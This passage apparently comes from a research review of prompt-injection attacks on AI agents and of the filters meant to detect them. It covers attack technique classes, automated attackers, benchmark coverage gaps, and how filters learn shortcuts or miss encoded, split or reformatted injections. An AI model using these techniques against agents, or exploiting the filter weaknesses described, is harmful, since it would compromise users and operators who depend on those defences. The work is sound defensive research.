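|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself, for example by cancelling earlier ones | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source, for example with fake system formatting | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How readable the text is, for example by encoding it | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply, such as urgency or authority | 29% | 67% |
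| Scenario framing | The situation, such as a role or a fictional world | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | The form of the response, for example by forbidding a refusal | 8% | 12% |

The templates come from PICorpus, which Damianakis and Psounis assembled from twenty public datasets. They converted the records to a common format and removed exact duplicates, which left 444,498 attack instructions. Where possible, they also separated each payload from the reusable template around it.

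They had Claude Opus 5.5 label 8,663 of these templates, listing every technique it found in each one and quoting the words that showed it. Damianakis also labelled 300 records without seeing the model's answers. The two sets of labels matched closely. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed and surplus labels, was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. This is good evidence that the model applied the definitions as their author intended, but because only one person labelled the records, it doesn't show whether other people would read the definitions the same way.

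The labels show large gaps in the benchmarks commonly used to test agent defences. If a class counts as covered when at least 5% of a benchmark's templates use it, ASB and InjecAgent cover two of the six classes, while AgentDojo and its successor AgentDyn cover four. None of these benchmarks has a template that uses scenario framing. Two collections cover all six classes with injections, but they have only 154 and 20 templates. A filter could catch every attack in InjecAgent without being tested on most of the classes in the table.

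### Can embeddings recover the techniques?

If embeddings grouped attacks by technique, developers could measure coverage without labelling anything. Damianakis and Psounis tested whether they do by removing the payloads from the 4,663 benchmark templates, embedding the remaining text and sorting the embeddings into 33 clusters. They compared the clusters with their labels using adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for a perfect match.

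An ordinary embedding model scored 0.36, lower than the 0.40 from grouping the templates by the benchmark they came from. When the researchers instructed the same model to represent how a prompt was built rather than what was being requested, the score rose to 0.51, which is still only about halfway between chance and a perfect match.

Each benchmark's characteristic wording evidently had a strong effect on the remaining errors. Within one benchmark, two templates with the same techniques landed in the same cluster 98% of the time, compared with 39% for templates with different techniques. Across benchmarks, templates with the same techniques shared a cluster only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for random pairs. If merging two datasets raises the average distance, the developer may therefore have added a new writing style but no new technique.

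### Success rate and coverage

Attack developers usually report how often their attacks succeed. In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) compared this success rate with the number of techniques that succeed. Their attacker, AutoPI, can either keep refining an existing attack or write an attack for every sub-technique in PIAtlas and then refine the failures. They ran both strategies and three other recent attackers on AgentDojo against the open model Qwen3.6-35B. The success rates below cover three of AgentDojo's four task groups, because AutoDojo doesn't support the fourth. The technique counts come from each attacker's longest run and include the fourth group where possible.

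| Attacker | Scenarios in which an attack succeeded | Successful techniques, out of 34 | Techniques per 98 successes | Vendi score per 98 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 97% | 21 | 16.5 | 5.9 |
| AutoPI, refining one attack | 87% | 20 | 14.9 | 8.0 |
| PIMiner | 82% | 22 | 20.4 | 9.7 |
| AutoPI, working through the list | 74% | 31 | 22.9 | 9.7 |
| AutoDojo | 62% | 21 | 18.9 | 3.4 |

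Climbing the Hill, which its developers trained in advance by reinforcement learning, succeeded most often, but over 99% of its successful attacks claimed some kind of authority. The clearest comparison is between AutoPI's two strategies, since they use the same attack-writing model. When both had up to 529 attempts per scenario on all four groups of tasks, refining one attack succeeded in 67% of scenarios and used 20 techniques, while working through the list succeeded in 43% and used 31.

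Comparing attackers at an equal number of successes matters because a larger sample has more chances to include rare techniques. If *N* attacks include *n*ₖ that use technique *k*, a random sample of *m* attacks contains on average

Σₖ [1 − C(*N* − *n*ₖ, *m*) / C(*N*, *m*)]

techniques, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. In the earlier set of 100 attacks, a random ten would include an average of 2.7 of the four techniques. Damianakis and Psounis estimated the corresponding figures for their attackers by drawing thousands of random samples. AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrank from nine techniques to 2.5. It was wider, at 26.0 to 20.8, when they left out the scenarios that AgentDojo's own standard attack could already break and compared 132 successes from each attacker.

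Equal samples don't remove every bias, because an attack that combines five techniques adds more to coverage than one that uses a single technique. On a second benchmark, with eight successful attacks per attacker, PIMiner covered 16.9 techniques and AutoPI 8.8, because each PIMiner attack had about three times as many technique labels. The researchers also measured the Jaccard distance between the sets of techniques in pairs of attacks. AutoPI's attacks were the most varied by that measure, but small sets tend to overlap less, so the comparison favours AutoPI.

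ASPIRE, which defines coverage differently, shows a similar conflict between success and variety. Its "exploit" component develops promising attacks, and its "explore" component looks for new ones. On AgentDojo's simulated applications, the exploit component alone succeeded in 45.5% of tests but found only 24 unique vulnerabilities, while the explore component alone succeeded in 40.0% and found 81. Using both raised the success rate to 52.4% and the number of vulnerabilities to 96.

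Each unique vulnerability is a combination of a harmful consequence, an injection method and a place to put the injection. A single method can therefore produce several vulnerabilities if it works in both emails and calendar entries, or leads to both a payment and a leak. Counting vulnerabilities this way is useful to someone securing an agent, who needs to know what can go wrong and where, but it is a weaker measure of whether a filter has been tested against many techniques.

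The choice of measure can also change which defence looks best. The filter PI-Guard reduced ASPIRE's success rate on AgentDojo from 52.4% to 42.0%. MELON, which reruns the agent with the user's task hidden to see whether it takes the same action, reduced it only to 51.0%. But Damianakis and Psounis point out that MELON removed more of the unique vulnerabilities, 18.8% compared with PI-Guard's 12.5%. The difference is about six vulnerabilities and could partly be due to chance, since repeated searches may find different ones. Neither defence reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

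### Whose list?

Every coverage figure depends on how attacks are divided into techniques. If another researcher split the 70-attack technique in the earlier example into seven techniques with 10 attacks each, the effective number of techniques would rise from 2.4 to 9.3, although the attacks would be the same. Damianakis and Psounis say that merging social engineering with scenario framing would be reasonable. They also report that none of the 1,488 categories in 44 earlier classification schemes required adding a seventh class to their scheme. But they did the matching themselves, and almost half of those categories describe something other than how an attack is built, such as its goal.

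The problem is worse for AutoPI, because its authors also wrote PIAtlas. AutoPI works through their list, and they then use the same list to compare AutoPI with attackers that didn't have it. An attacker that tries every item on a list will probably cover more of it, even if its attacks are no more varied in any other way.

The researchers ran several checks in response to this objection. Three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each successful attack without information about which attacker wrote it, and a technique counted only if at least two calls agreed. AutoPI therefore got no credit merely for intending to use a technique. Only 73% of the scenarios broken by its new attacks received the label for the sub-technique it had tried to use. These checks make the labelling fairer, but the labels still come from the same list.

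Embeddings provide a check that doesn't use PIAtlas categories. The researchers replaced each attack's goal with a placeholder so that different requests would not count as variety. With an embedding model instructed to focus on how attacks are built, AutoPI and PIMiner tied on the Vendi score. With a different model and no such instruction, PIMiner led by 13.9 to at most 11.8. When the researchers left out the scenarios that the standard attack could break, AutoPI led with both models. This check therefore supports the claim that AutoPI's attacks are more varied on the harder scenarios, but not that it has a general lead as large as 31 techniques to 22.

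Damianakis and Psounis have not yet run AutoPI with another taxonomy. In a stronger test, outside researchers would relabel the successful attacks from all the attackers, using a taxonomy they drew up without reference to PIAtlas.

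## What does a filter learn from attacks built on a few templates?

A filter trained on attacks built from only a few templates can learn to recognise the templates instead of the hostile requests inside them. Researchers call a feature like this a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but has no stable link to attacks.

### A filter that learns one phrase

Suppose a developer trains a filter on attacks from generator A, and 95% of them contain the same stock phrase. The phrase also appears in 20% of attacks from another generator, B, and in 1% of harmless texts. A toy filter that flags only this phrase would detect 95% of the attacks from A and 20% of those from B, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The AUC of a filter with only two scores is (1 + *d* − *f*)/2, where *d* is the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. That gives 0.97 on A and about 0.60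 on B, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

A random train-test split can't reveal the problem. If the developer shuffles A's attacks, trains on 90% of them and tests on the rest, the phrase appears in about 95% of both parts, so the measured detection rate is about 95%. Testing 10,000 attacks instead of 1,000 narrows the margin of error but doesn't bring the result closer to 20%. The developer would see the drop only by testing on attacks from another source, such as B.

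A model with millions of parameters could learn much more than one phrase, but it has little reason to. In a training set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts, the phrase alone gives the right label 97% of the time, so only the other 3% of examples push training toward anything else. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, express this with mutual information, which measures how many bits a feature reveals about the label. Shortcuts become likely, they argue, when

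*I*(*φ*(*x*); *z*) ≫ *I*(intent(*x*); *z*)

where *φ*(*x*) is a surface feature of the prompt *x*, and *z* is its label. In the toy example, the label holds one bit, and the phrase reveals 0.82 bits of it for A's attacks but only 0.08 for B's. Taken literally, the inequality can't hold in a correctly labelled dataset, because intent then determines the label and no feature can reveal more. A weaker version is enough for the argument: the phrase reveals nearly as much as intent does and is far easier to detect.

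A filter can also learn to use position in the prompt as a shortcut, since many training sets put the injected instruction near the end. Li, Yu and colleagues joined pairs of harmless exam questions into single prompts and gave them to a version of Llama 3 trained with StruQ, a method meant to make models resist injections. The model refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, compared with 0.5% and 4% for the original Llama 3. StruQ changes the language model instead of adding a filter, but its training data also puts the injected instruction near the end.

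### New templates and harmless encoded text

Developers can remove the shortcuts they anticipate a filter might learn. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, generated 5,441 prompts, most of which contain a task, a quoted document and one inserted instruction. Hostile and harmless instructions both appear inside the quotation and after it, so a rule based only on position labelled 54.4% of these prompts correctly. Harmless prompts also use words such as "ignore" and "override", so these words alone don't identify an attack.

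Akhi then fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, a small language model that many filters are built on. The filter scored 100% on a random tenth of the training pool, where about 70% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. A second test included three types of attack absent from training: disguised text (mostly encoded), payloads split into pieces, and attacks in other languages. Accuracy fell to 75.5%. Flagging every prompt would have scored 66%. A filter trained on a quarter of the data scored 76.2%, so the extra examples of familiar attacks brought no measurable benefit on this test.

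Akhi added 24 disguised and split attacks to the training data, which had contained neither type. Accuracy on the harmless prompts and the remaining attacks of those types rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. The filter could have improved by memorising wording, because the attacks were built from few parts. The 300 disguised attacks combine six opening phrases with five encodings, and the 180 split ones combine four connecting phrases with five pairs of variable names. With only 50 combinations across 480 attacks, 24 examples could reveal much of the wording in the test.

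To check whether the filter was simply memorising templates, Akhi drew the 24 added examples from three openings, two encodings, two connecting phrases and two pairs of names, and used none of these parts in the test attacks. Accuracy still rose from 80.6% to 97.6%, and the filter caught every attack. The starting accuracy was only 6.6 points above the 74% that a filter that flagged nothing would have scored, because about three quarters of the test prompts were harmless. But the improvement is evidence against simple memorisation.

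The filter still hadn't learned to recognise hostile intent. Akhi wrote another 200 prompts using new encodings and ways of splitting text, and half of them contained harmless instructions. The table shows how often the filter labelled each kind correctly.

| Prompt | Without the 24 examples | With the 24 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded, hostile | 23.3% | 96.0% |
| Encoded, harmless | 92.0% | 9.3% |
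| Split, hostile | 96.0% | 100% |
| Split, harmless | 76.7% | 35.3% |

After seeing the examples, the filter flagged nine out of ten harmless encoded texts. The training data contained no harmless encoded text, so the filter had learned a shortcut: it treated encoding itself as a sign of an attack, even in encodings it had never seen. Testing on new templates can therefore rule out memorised wording, but not a shortcut that works for every attack using the same technique. Some operators whose users never send encoded text might accept this shortcut, but in a coding assistant it would cause constant false alarms. Two published filters from ProtectAI, a security company, have the same weakness and let through only 8% and 12% of the harmless encoded texts.

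Akhi also tried the filters on 60 human-written injections and 56 legitimate prompts from a public dataset by deepset, a software company. Akhi's filter caught 22% of the injections, and ProtectAI's two filters caught 42% and 37%. None of the three flagged a legitimate prompt. A filter that deepset had trained on other examples from the same dataset caught 98%, but it flagged 332 of the 418 harmless prompts in Akhi's synthetic test.

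These results show that a filter can do well on data from its own source and badly on data from another, but not that human authorship caused the difference, because the two datasets also differ in format and kinds of attack. The lower detection rates also have standard errors of five or six percentage points, because they are based on only 60 injections.

### What an audit found in unique texts

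Akhi knew in advance that position and vocabulary could be shortcuts. Other regularities are harder to predict, as Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) found in *AgentDrift* when they audited their own dataset. They had used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to write 12,536 simulated agent runs. Some runs contain successful attacks, some contain attacks that the agent resists, and the rest are harmless, including some designed to look suspicious.

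The injections appear in 7,036 tool outputs, and 99.7% of these are unique. Yet 28.9% name an address at the same made-up domain, and 25.0% contain the same four-word sequence. Among the harmless runs that look suspicious, about three quarters mention $5,000, and about three quarters mention an audit address at the user's company. A filter could learn to treat the domain as a sign of attack and the sum of money as a sign of safety. Pinjari and Saint-Germain attribute the repetition partly to the generation prompts, each of which contained a single worked example.

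The generator also produced less variety than it was asked for. Each prompt assigned the attack one of six goals, such as stealing data, causing damage or corrupting the agent's reasoning. Sending something to an outside address should be typical of data theft and uncommon elsewhere, but it happened in 57% of the theft attacks and in 47% to 54% of the attacks for each other goal. Counting the assigned goals would therefore overestimate the variety of the attacks.

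The strongest regularity came from an accident in the software that generated the runs. Each run has a fictional user with an employer and contacts. The generation jobs for different categories started at the same time, so most of them created separate lists of users. As a result, in four of the five subject areas, a user usually appears in only one category. Pinjari and Saint-Germain wrote a simple lookup that finds the training runs with the same user and predicts the most common category among them. It correctly predicted whether a run contained a successful attack 86.1% of the time, compared with 55.8% for always choosing the more common answer. Its accuracy was only 47.7% in the email runs, where all the jobs happened to share one list. Measuring the variety of the attacks would not reveal this problem, because the problem is unrelated to how the attacks are written.

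The audit shows which shortcuts a filter could use, but not whether any trained filter uses them. A simple classifier using six surface features, such as suspicious keywords and outside recipients, caught only 55.4% of the successful attacks, so cues of that sort aren't enough to identify them all. However, the classifier had no access to users' identities. Pinjari and Saint-Germain advise replacing names, domains and amounts with placeholders, or making sure that no fictional user appears in both training and test data.

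### Harmless text with suspicious words

Narrow harmless data causes the opposite error, called over-defence, in which a filter flags harmless text because it contains words common in attacks. The toy filter's 1% false-positive rate holds only for harmless texts like those the developer collected. If the stock phrase appears in 30% of messages to a security help desk, the filter will flag 30% of them.

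*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced NotInject, a test of whether filters flag harmless text because it contains words common in attacks. The researchers looked for words that ranked much higher by frequency in collections of attacks than in harmless text, then narrowed the list with the help of a language model and three people with security expertise. GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless texts containing one, two or three of these trigger words, and the researchers checked the results by hand. Meta's original Prompt Guard let through fewer than 1% of the texts, and ProtectAI's second filter let through 57%.

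A good score on NotInject means little by itself, since a filter that never flags anything would get 100%. Llama Guard 3, a general safety model from Meta, let through 99.7% of the NotInject texts but caught only 28% of the attacks in Li and Liu's other tests.

Some filters flag far fewer harmless texts once the trigger words are deleted. On NotInject texts with three trigger words, Li, Yu and colleagues found that ProtectAI's filter flagged 53.9% before the deletion and 23.8% after it. Prompt Guard 2's rate fell from 11.5% to 1.7%. The rate for deepset's filter hardly changed, from 87.6% to 86.7%. That filter also flagged 66% of ordinary harmless prompts, so its false positives don't depend mainly on the trigger words.

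### PIGuard's remedy

Li and Liu also built a filter, first called InjecGuard and later renamed PIGuard. After training it once, they gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token that the filter flagged had to be a shortcut. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 harmless texts containing random combinations of the flagged tokens. Li and Liu added these texts to the training data and retrained the filter from scratch. The table shows the effect of each step.

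| Training data | NotInject texts passed | Other harmless texts passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 75.2% | 78.5% | 70.2% |
| With 435 generated attacks added | 64.3% | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| With 1,000 harmless texts added as well | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

The 435 generated attacks covered 17 formats, such as web pages and spreadsheets, that were rare in the public data. They made up less than 3% of the training attacks, yet the share of NotInject texts that the filter passed fell by 11 percentage points. As with Akhi's 24 examples, adding attacks improved detection but made the filter more likely to flag harmless text that resembled them. Retraining from scratch was important, because the filter passed only 68.1% of NotInject texts when Li and Liu instead continued training the existing one on the new harmless texts.

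The jump to 87.3% probably overstates how well the remedy works elsewhere. Li and Liu used GPT-4o-mini to write both NotInject and the 1,000 training texts, and both times they prompted it for harmless text containing one to three suspicious terms. The smaller rise on other harmless texts, from 81.4% to 85.7%, is better evidence because those texts came from separate benchmarks. Checking tokens one at a time also can't find shortcuts that depend on a format or a combination of words.

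The conference version, *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports a 30.4% improvement over the best existing model. The first version of the paper reported a 30.8% relative improvement in average accuracy over the best open filter and a lead of about six percentage points over the best commercial one. All these results come from text benchmarks and don't establish how PIGuard performs on an agent's tool outputs.

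### When the remedy is narrow too

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested whether harmless examples from one source reduce false alarms on text from another. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 on 27,093 attacks and harmless texts. On held-out texts from the same sources, the model had an F1 score of 0.988 and a false-positive rate of 1.2%. They then tested it on two sets of harmless texts about subjects such as security and system prompts. It flagged 48.1% of the 600 texts written for the benchmark and 31.4% of the 872 prompts selected by topic from public collections. Both sets are deliberately difficult, so neither figure predicts the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic.

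Next, Shire and Kim added 419 harmless texts to the training data, written in a style similar to the benchmark's 600 harmless texts. The false-positive rate on those 600 fell from 48.1% to 0.1%. On the public prompts, it went from 31.4% to 31.0%, which is within the normal variation between training runs. Using fewer of the added texts made no clear difference. A developer who tested only on the 600 would have concluded that over-defence was solved. Shire and Kim did not try adding harmless examples from public collections, which might have worked better.

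The filter makes many of its errors with high confidence, so raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. In one training run, 32% of the difficult harmless texts scored at least 0.9 out of 1. Across five runs, no threshold kept the F1 score at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10% of the public prompts.

The simplest filter in the study suggests a cause. It assigns a weight to each word and pair of words, and some of its largest weights were for "tool", "internal", "disregard" and "system". It gave a score of 0.85 to a harmless request for help writing a system prompt that would resist hijacking. The fine-tuned models may rely on similar words, but Shire and Kim could not inspect them in the same way.

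ProtectAI's filter, which Shire and Kim used without further training, did better. It flagged only 8.3% of the public prompts and caught 86% of the attacks in the main test, but it also flagged 41% of the 600 harmless texts written for the benchmark. A developer's choice of harmless test set could therefore determine which filter looks better.

Shire and Kim's DeBERTa filter also caught 98.7% of 405 attacks disguised with look-alike letters, digits in place of letters, or invisible characters. Its training data included the same kinds of disguise, so this is weak evidence that it would catch new ones. Akhi's filter, trained without disguised attacks, caught only 18% of those in its test.

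Changes in layout caused more errors. Shire and Kim took 333 of the difficult harmless texts and made three versions of each: one wrapped in JSON (a common data format), one padded with other text, and one with a fake system instruction at the start. The filter flagged 81% of these versions overall, and 92% of those with the fake instruction. It had flagged 38% of the full set of difficult texts in their original form, so changing the layout roughly doubled the error rate. Some of the additional flags may be legitimate, since an official-looking opening could make a borderline text more like an attack.

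PIDS-Bench may also contain a shortcut. GPT-4o-mini paraphrased every harmless text in the main dataset, whereas about half of the attacks came from existing public datasets. A filter could learn to treat GPT-4o-mini's style as a sign of safety and become more likely to flag prompts that real users typed. Running the filter on the same public prompts before and after paraphrasing would show how much this matters. The filter is unlikely to rely on style alone, because a smaller model trained on the same data flagged fewer than 3% of harmless medical, financial and programming texts from outside collections, although it flagged 25% of legal texts.

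## How far do scores fall on attacks from a source the filter has not seen?

The toy filter that had learned one stock phrase missed most attacks from a second generator. Real filters use many features, so nobody can predict how far their scores will fall on a new source without testing them. Fomin (2026) ran such a test in *When Benchmarks Lie*, using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious.

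### Leaving out one dataset at a time

The datasets include harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password, as well as harmless emails and instructions. Fomin ran every text through a language model, recorded the activations at the end of the user's message, and trained linear probes on those activations to tell attacks from harmless text.

He first used five-fold cross-validation, which shuffles all the texts together, divides them into five parts, and tests on each part after training on the other four. Every dataset contributes to all five parts, so the probe has always seen texts from the same source as its test. The leave-one-dataset-out test removes that advantage. The score for dataset *D*ᵢ is

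LODOᵢ = *M*(*f*₋ᵢ, *D*ᵢ)

where *f*₋ᵢ is a probe trained on every dataset except *D*ᵢ, and *M* is a measure such as accuracy. Fomin merged two password-extraction datasets that share a system prompt, which left 17 rounds of training and testing. He repeated the comparison on four open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba.

| Model whose activations the probe reads | AUC in cross-validation | AUC with each dataset left out |
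|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports that scores fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the rounded scores for the smallest model differ by slightly more. On Llama-3.1-8B, the chance that a random harmless text outscores a random attack rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The loss matters even more to an operator who can tolerate few false alarms, because at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the Llama probe caught only about a fifth of the jailbreaks and indirect injections from datasets it hadn't trained on.

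The way Fomin calculated the AUC may account for part of the fall. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only attacks or only harmless texts, so they have no AUC of their own, and he pooled the scores from all the rounds. This means attacks scored by one probe are compared with harmless texts scored by another, and the scores may not be on quite the same scale. The best threshold varied across datasets from 0.01 to 0.73.

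Accuracy on each dataset, which doesn't mix the probes in this way, also fell. Six datasets have official test sets, which allow a comparison between a probe trained on other texts from the dataset and one trained without that dataset.

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy when the source is familiar | Accuracy when the source is new | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, injections and harmless text | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
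| Mosscap | Password extraction | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks, role-play and harmless text | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | Harmless company email | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | Injections and harmless text | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | Injections and harmless text | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns come from different samples, and deepset's test set has only 116 texts, so its small fall in accuracy could be chance. SafeGuard's result may mean that other datasets in the collection resemble it. Fomin warns that the test understates how far accuracy falls in real use when several datasets were made in similar ways. A new source can also cause false alarms, as the probe trained without the Enron dataset flagged 17% of that dataset's ordinary company emails.

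The results also depend on the underlying model. When Fomin trained probes without InjecAgent, which hides injections in tool responses, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks and the one on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. On the larger Llama-3.3-70B, the probe caught 29% or 65%, depending on which layer it read.

### What the probes rely on

To find out whether the probes were using shortcuts, Fomin trained another probe on features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can often describe what one of these features responds to, such as role-play or garbled characters, but they can rarely do this for a single raw activation.

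The probe gives each feature *j* a weight *w*ⱼ. Fomin retrained it without each dataset in turn and calculated the feature's retention:

*r*ⱼ = minᵢ (*w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / *w*ⱼ)

Here *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is the weight when dataset *i* is left out. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, stays near 1.9 in most rounds, and falls to 0.06 when one dataset is left out. Its retention is 0.03, because only the worst round counts. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 on Gemma-3-27B. These counts depend on the chosen cut-off. On Llama, a cut-off of 0.3 gives 7 shortcuts and 0.7 gives 28.

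Six of the 14 were active at least 1.5 times as often on attacks as on harmless text, so checking only how well they separate the two groups would have missed them. However, low retention doesn't prove that a feature is spurious. A feature that detects a genuine attack technique will also lose its weight if the only dataset containing that technique is removed.

Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which dataset a text came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using the autoencoder's features and 89.1% using raw activations, compared with 5.6% for guessing. The information a filter would need to recognise its sources is therefore easy to find, although this doesn't show that the attack probes use it.

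Removing the 14 shortcuts barely changed the average AUC on unseen datasets containing both attacks and harmless text, which went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin suggests that other features carry the same information, and he explicitly does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The retention measure can identify features that depend on a particular dataset, but deleting them won't repair the filter.

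### Seven remedies that did not close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on where its training data came from. All but the last used Llama-3.1-8B.

| Remedy | Change in overall score on left-out datasets, in points |
|---|---|
| Penalise internal representations that reveal a text's dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify datasets | −1.75 |
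| Give texts from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| The same, with a milder adjustment | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance attacks and harmless texts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Set 22 shortcut features to zero, on Gemma-3-27B | +0.7 |

The most informative attempt was removing directions that identify the dataset, which lowered the score by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02 points on average, so the loss suggests that some of the information identifying a dataset also helps to identify attacks. The effect varied widely between datasets, with accuracy rising by 21 points on the LLMail-Inject contest entries and falling by 34 on InjecAgent.

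Fomin did not tune the seven methods exhaustively, so better settings might improve the results. But all seven only reweight the same training texts or remove features, so none can add information about a technique missing from those texts.

### Datasets with only one label

The makeup of Fomin's collection could exaggerate the gap. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless texts. A filter can label these texts correctly just by recognising which dataset they come from, which raises its cross-validation score but doesn't help on a new source. The fall might be much smaller if each dataset contained both attacks and harmless texts.

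Fomin looks separately at the datasets that mix attacks with harmless texts. On five of them, accuracy was 12.5 points lower when the dataset was left out of training than in cross-validation, with falls ranging from 3.4 to 22.2 points. He excluded the sixth, BIPIA, because 95% of its texts are attacks; including it would have raised the figure to 41.1 points. He also notes that easy harmless datasets make the overall gap look smaller, because the probes label them almost perfectly under either test.

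This is good evidence that the gap extends beyond single-label datasets, but training on such datasets may still be harmful. At least 11 of the 14 shortcuts on Llama depended on datasets that contain only attacks, and Fomin does not report results for probes trained only on mixed datasets.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe for harmful requests on one harmless dataset and one malicious dataset. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out texts from the same two datasets, but caught only 0% to 43% of the requests in HarmBench and AdvBench, which they had not seen. Larger models didn't help. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma caught none of the HarmBench requests after training on one of the malicious datasets.

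To find the cause, they had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure. A question about making a bomb, for example, became one about making bread. The probes labelled only 8% to 37% of these rewritten requests as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the figure rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had therefore learned how the malicious datasets phrase their requests. Training them to separate just two datasets did little to make them learn anything else, and the near-zero detection rates probably reflect that training design more than a weakness of probes in general.

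### Other filters, other winners

Text classifiers lose accuracy on new sources too, and the best type of filter can change with the source. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained several filters on 694 prompts from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and deepset. They tested the filters on other prompts from those sources and on three new combinations of attacks and harmless text. The table gives the macro-F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for attacks and harmless text), then the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate.

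| Filter | Familiar sources | HarmBench attacks, ordinary instructions | New injections, NotInject's harmless texts | Qualifire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.60; 28% | 0.50; 11% | 0.81; 23% | 0.67; 4% |
| Text embeddings | 0.83; 51% | 0.72; 19% | 0.61; 1% | 0.72; 6% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.95; 55% | 0.75; 44% | 0.64; 11% | 0.64; 10% |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.93; 74% | 0.75; 34% | 0.73; 35% | 0.64; 10% |

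The two fine-tuned models did best on sources seen in training, but a classifier based on simple word counts had the highest macro-F1 score on a test that combined new injections with NotInject's harmless texts. The word-count classifier did better on this test than on the sources it was trained on, presumably because the new attacks used conspicuous words. When Akinrele and Gowda added hand-written flags for suspicious phrases, its score on the test fell from 0.81 to 0.62. NotInject's harmless texts contain many of the same phrases.

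Combining embeddings with a rule-based score for attempts to override instructions or imitate a privileged message gave the best macro-F1 score on Qualifire, 0.73, compared with 0.72 for embeddings alone. None of the filters would be much use on Qualifire at a 1% false-positive rate. The training set is small, and the scores of a filter trained on more data might fall less. The familiar test has only 40 harmless prompts, so a 1% false-positive rate there allows no false alarms.

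A threshold chosen on one source can also fail on another. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set the thresholds of three released filters so that each flagged about 1% of deepset's harmless prompts, then tested them on other datasets at the same thresholds. The share of attacks they missed ranged from 1% to 97%. The filters gave the missed attacks an average attack probability of 0.01 or less, so slightly lower thresholds would have caught few of them.

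A language model used as a judge does not have to be trained on particular datasets, but its results depend on its instructions. Fomin tried four prompts with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge. Detection of indirect injections ranged from 11%, with a 1.4% false-positive rate, to 93%, with an 18.9% false-positive rate. The most sensitive prompt flagged 91% of BIPIA's harmless emails.

*Prompt-Injection Classification*, a small project by Behring (2026), reports an even worse result. Behring trained filters on four collections of direct injections and tested them on indirect injections, attacks on agents, and jailbreak-style questions. The AUC of a probe on an otherwise unchanged language model fell from 0.907 to 0.515, close to guessing. The AUC of a fine-tuned version fell from 0.993 to about 0.38, so it usually scored harmless texts above attacks.

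The choice of harmless texts helps explain how a filter could do worse than guessing. About 85% of them came from NotInject and XSTest, two collections of harmless prompts with suspicious wording, while many of the attacks lacked the usual phrases of direct injections. A filter that had learned those phrases would rate the harmless texts as more suspicious than the attacks. Behring proposes a similar explanation but has not checked it against individual predictions. The test also has only 412 attacks.

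### Predicting a guardrail's errors

An operator may be unable to measure these losses directly, because privacy rules can prevent staff from reading users' prompts. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested whether a second model, given a text and a guardrail's decision, could predict whether the decision was correct. The Microsoft team used 13 datasets and left out each one in turn when training the second model or choosing its examples. They did not retrain the guardrails.

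The three guardrails, from IBM, Alibaba and OpenAI, were right on 58%, 68% and 69% of texts, averaged over the datasets. A predictor that always said the guardrail was right would therefore have the same accuracy. Given ten labelled examples, GPT-5.4 predicted whether the guardrails were right with 84%, 79% and 83% accuracy, using its best prompts. The largest gain was about 26 points, for IBM's guardrail.

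These gains are less surprising given that a guardrail's decision has only two possible values, so predicting that it is wrong amounts to choosing the other label. A predictor that is right about the guardrail's correctness 84% of the time therefore also classifies attacks with 84% accuracy. GPT-5.4 reached roughly 80% whichever guardrail it was checking, which suggests that it was mostly classifying the texts itself. That would explain why the weakest guardrail gained most.

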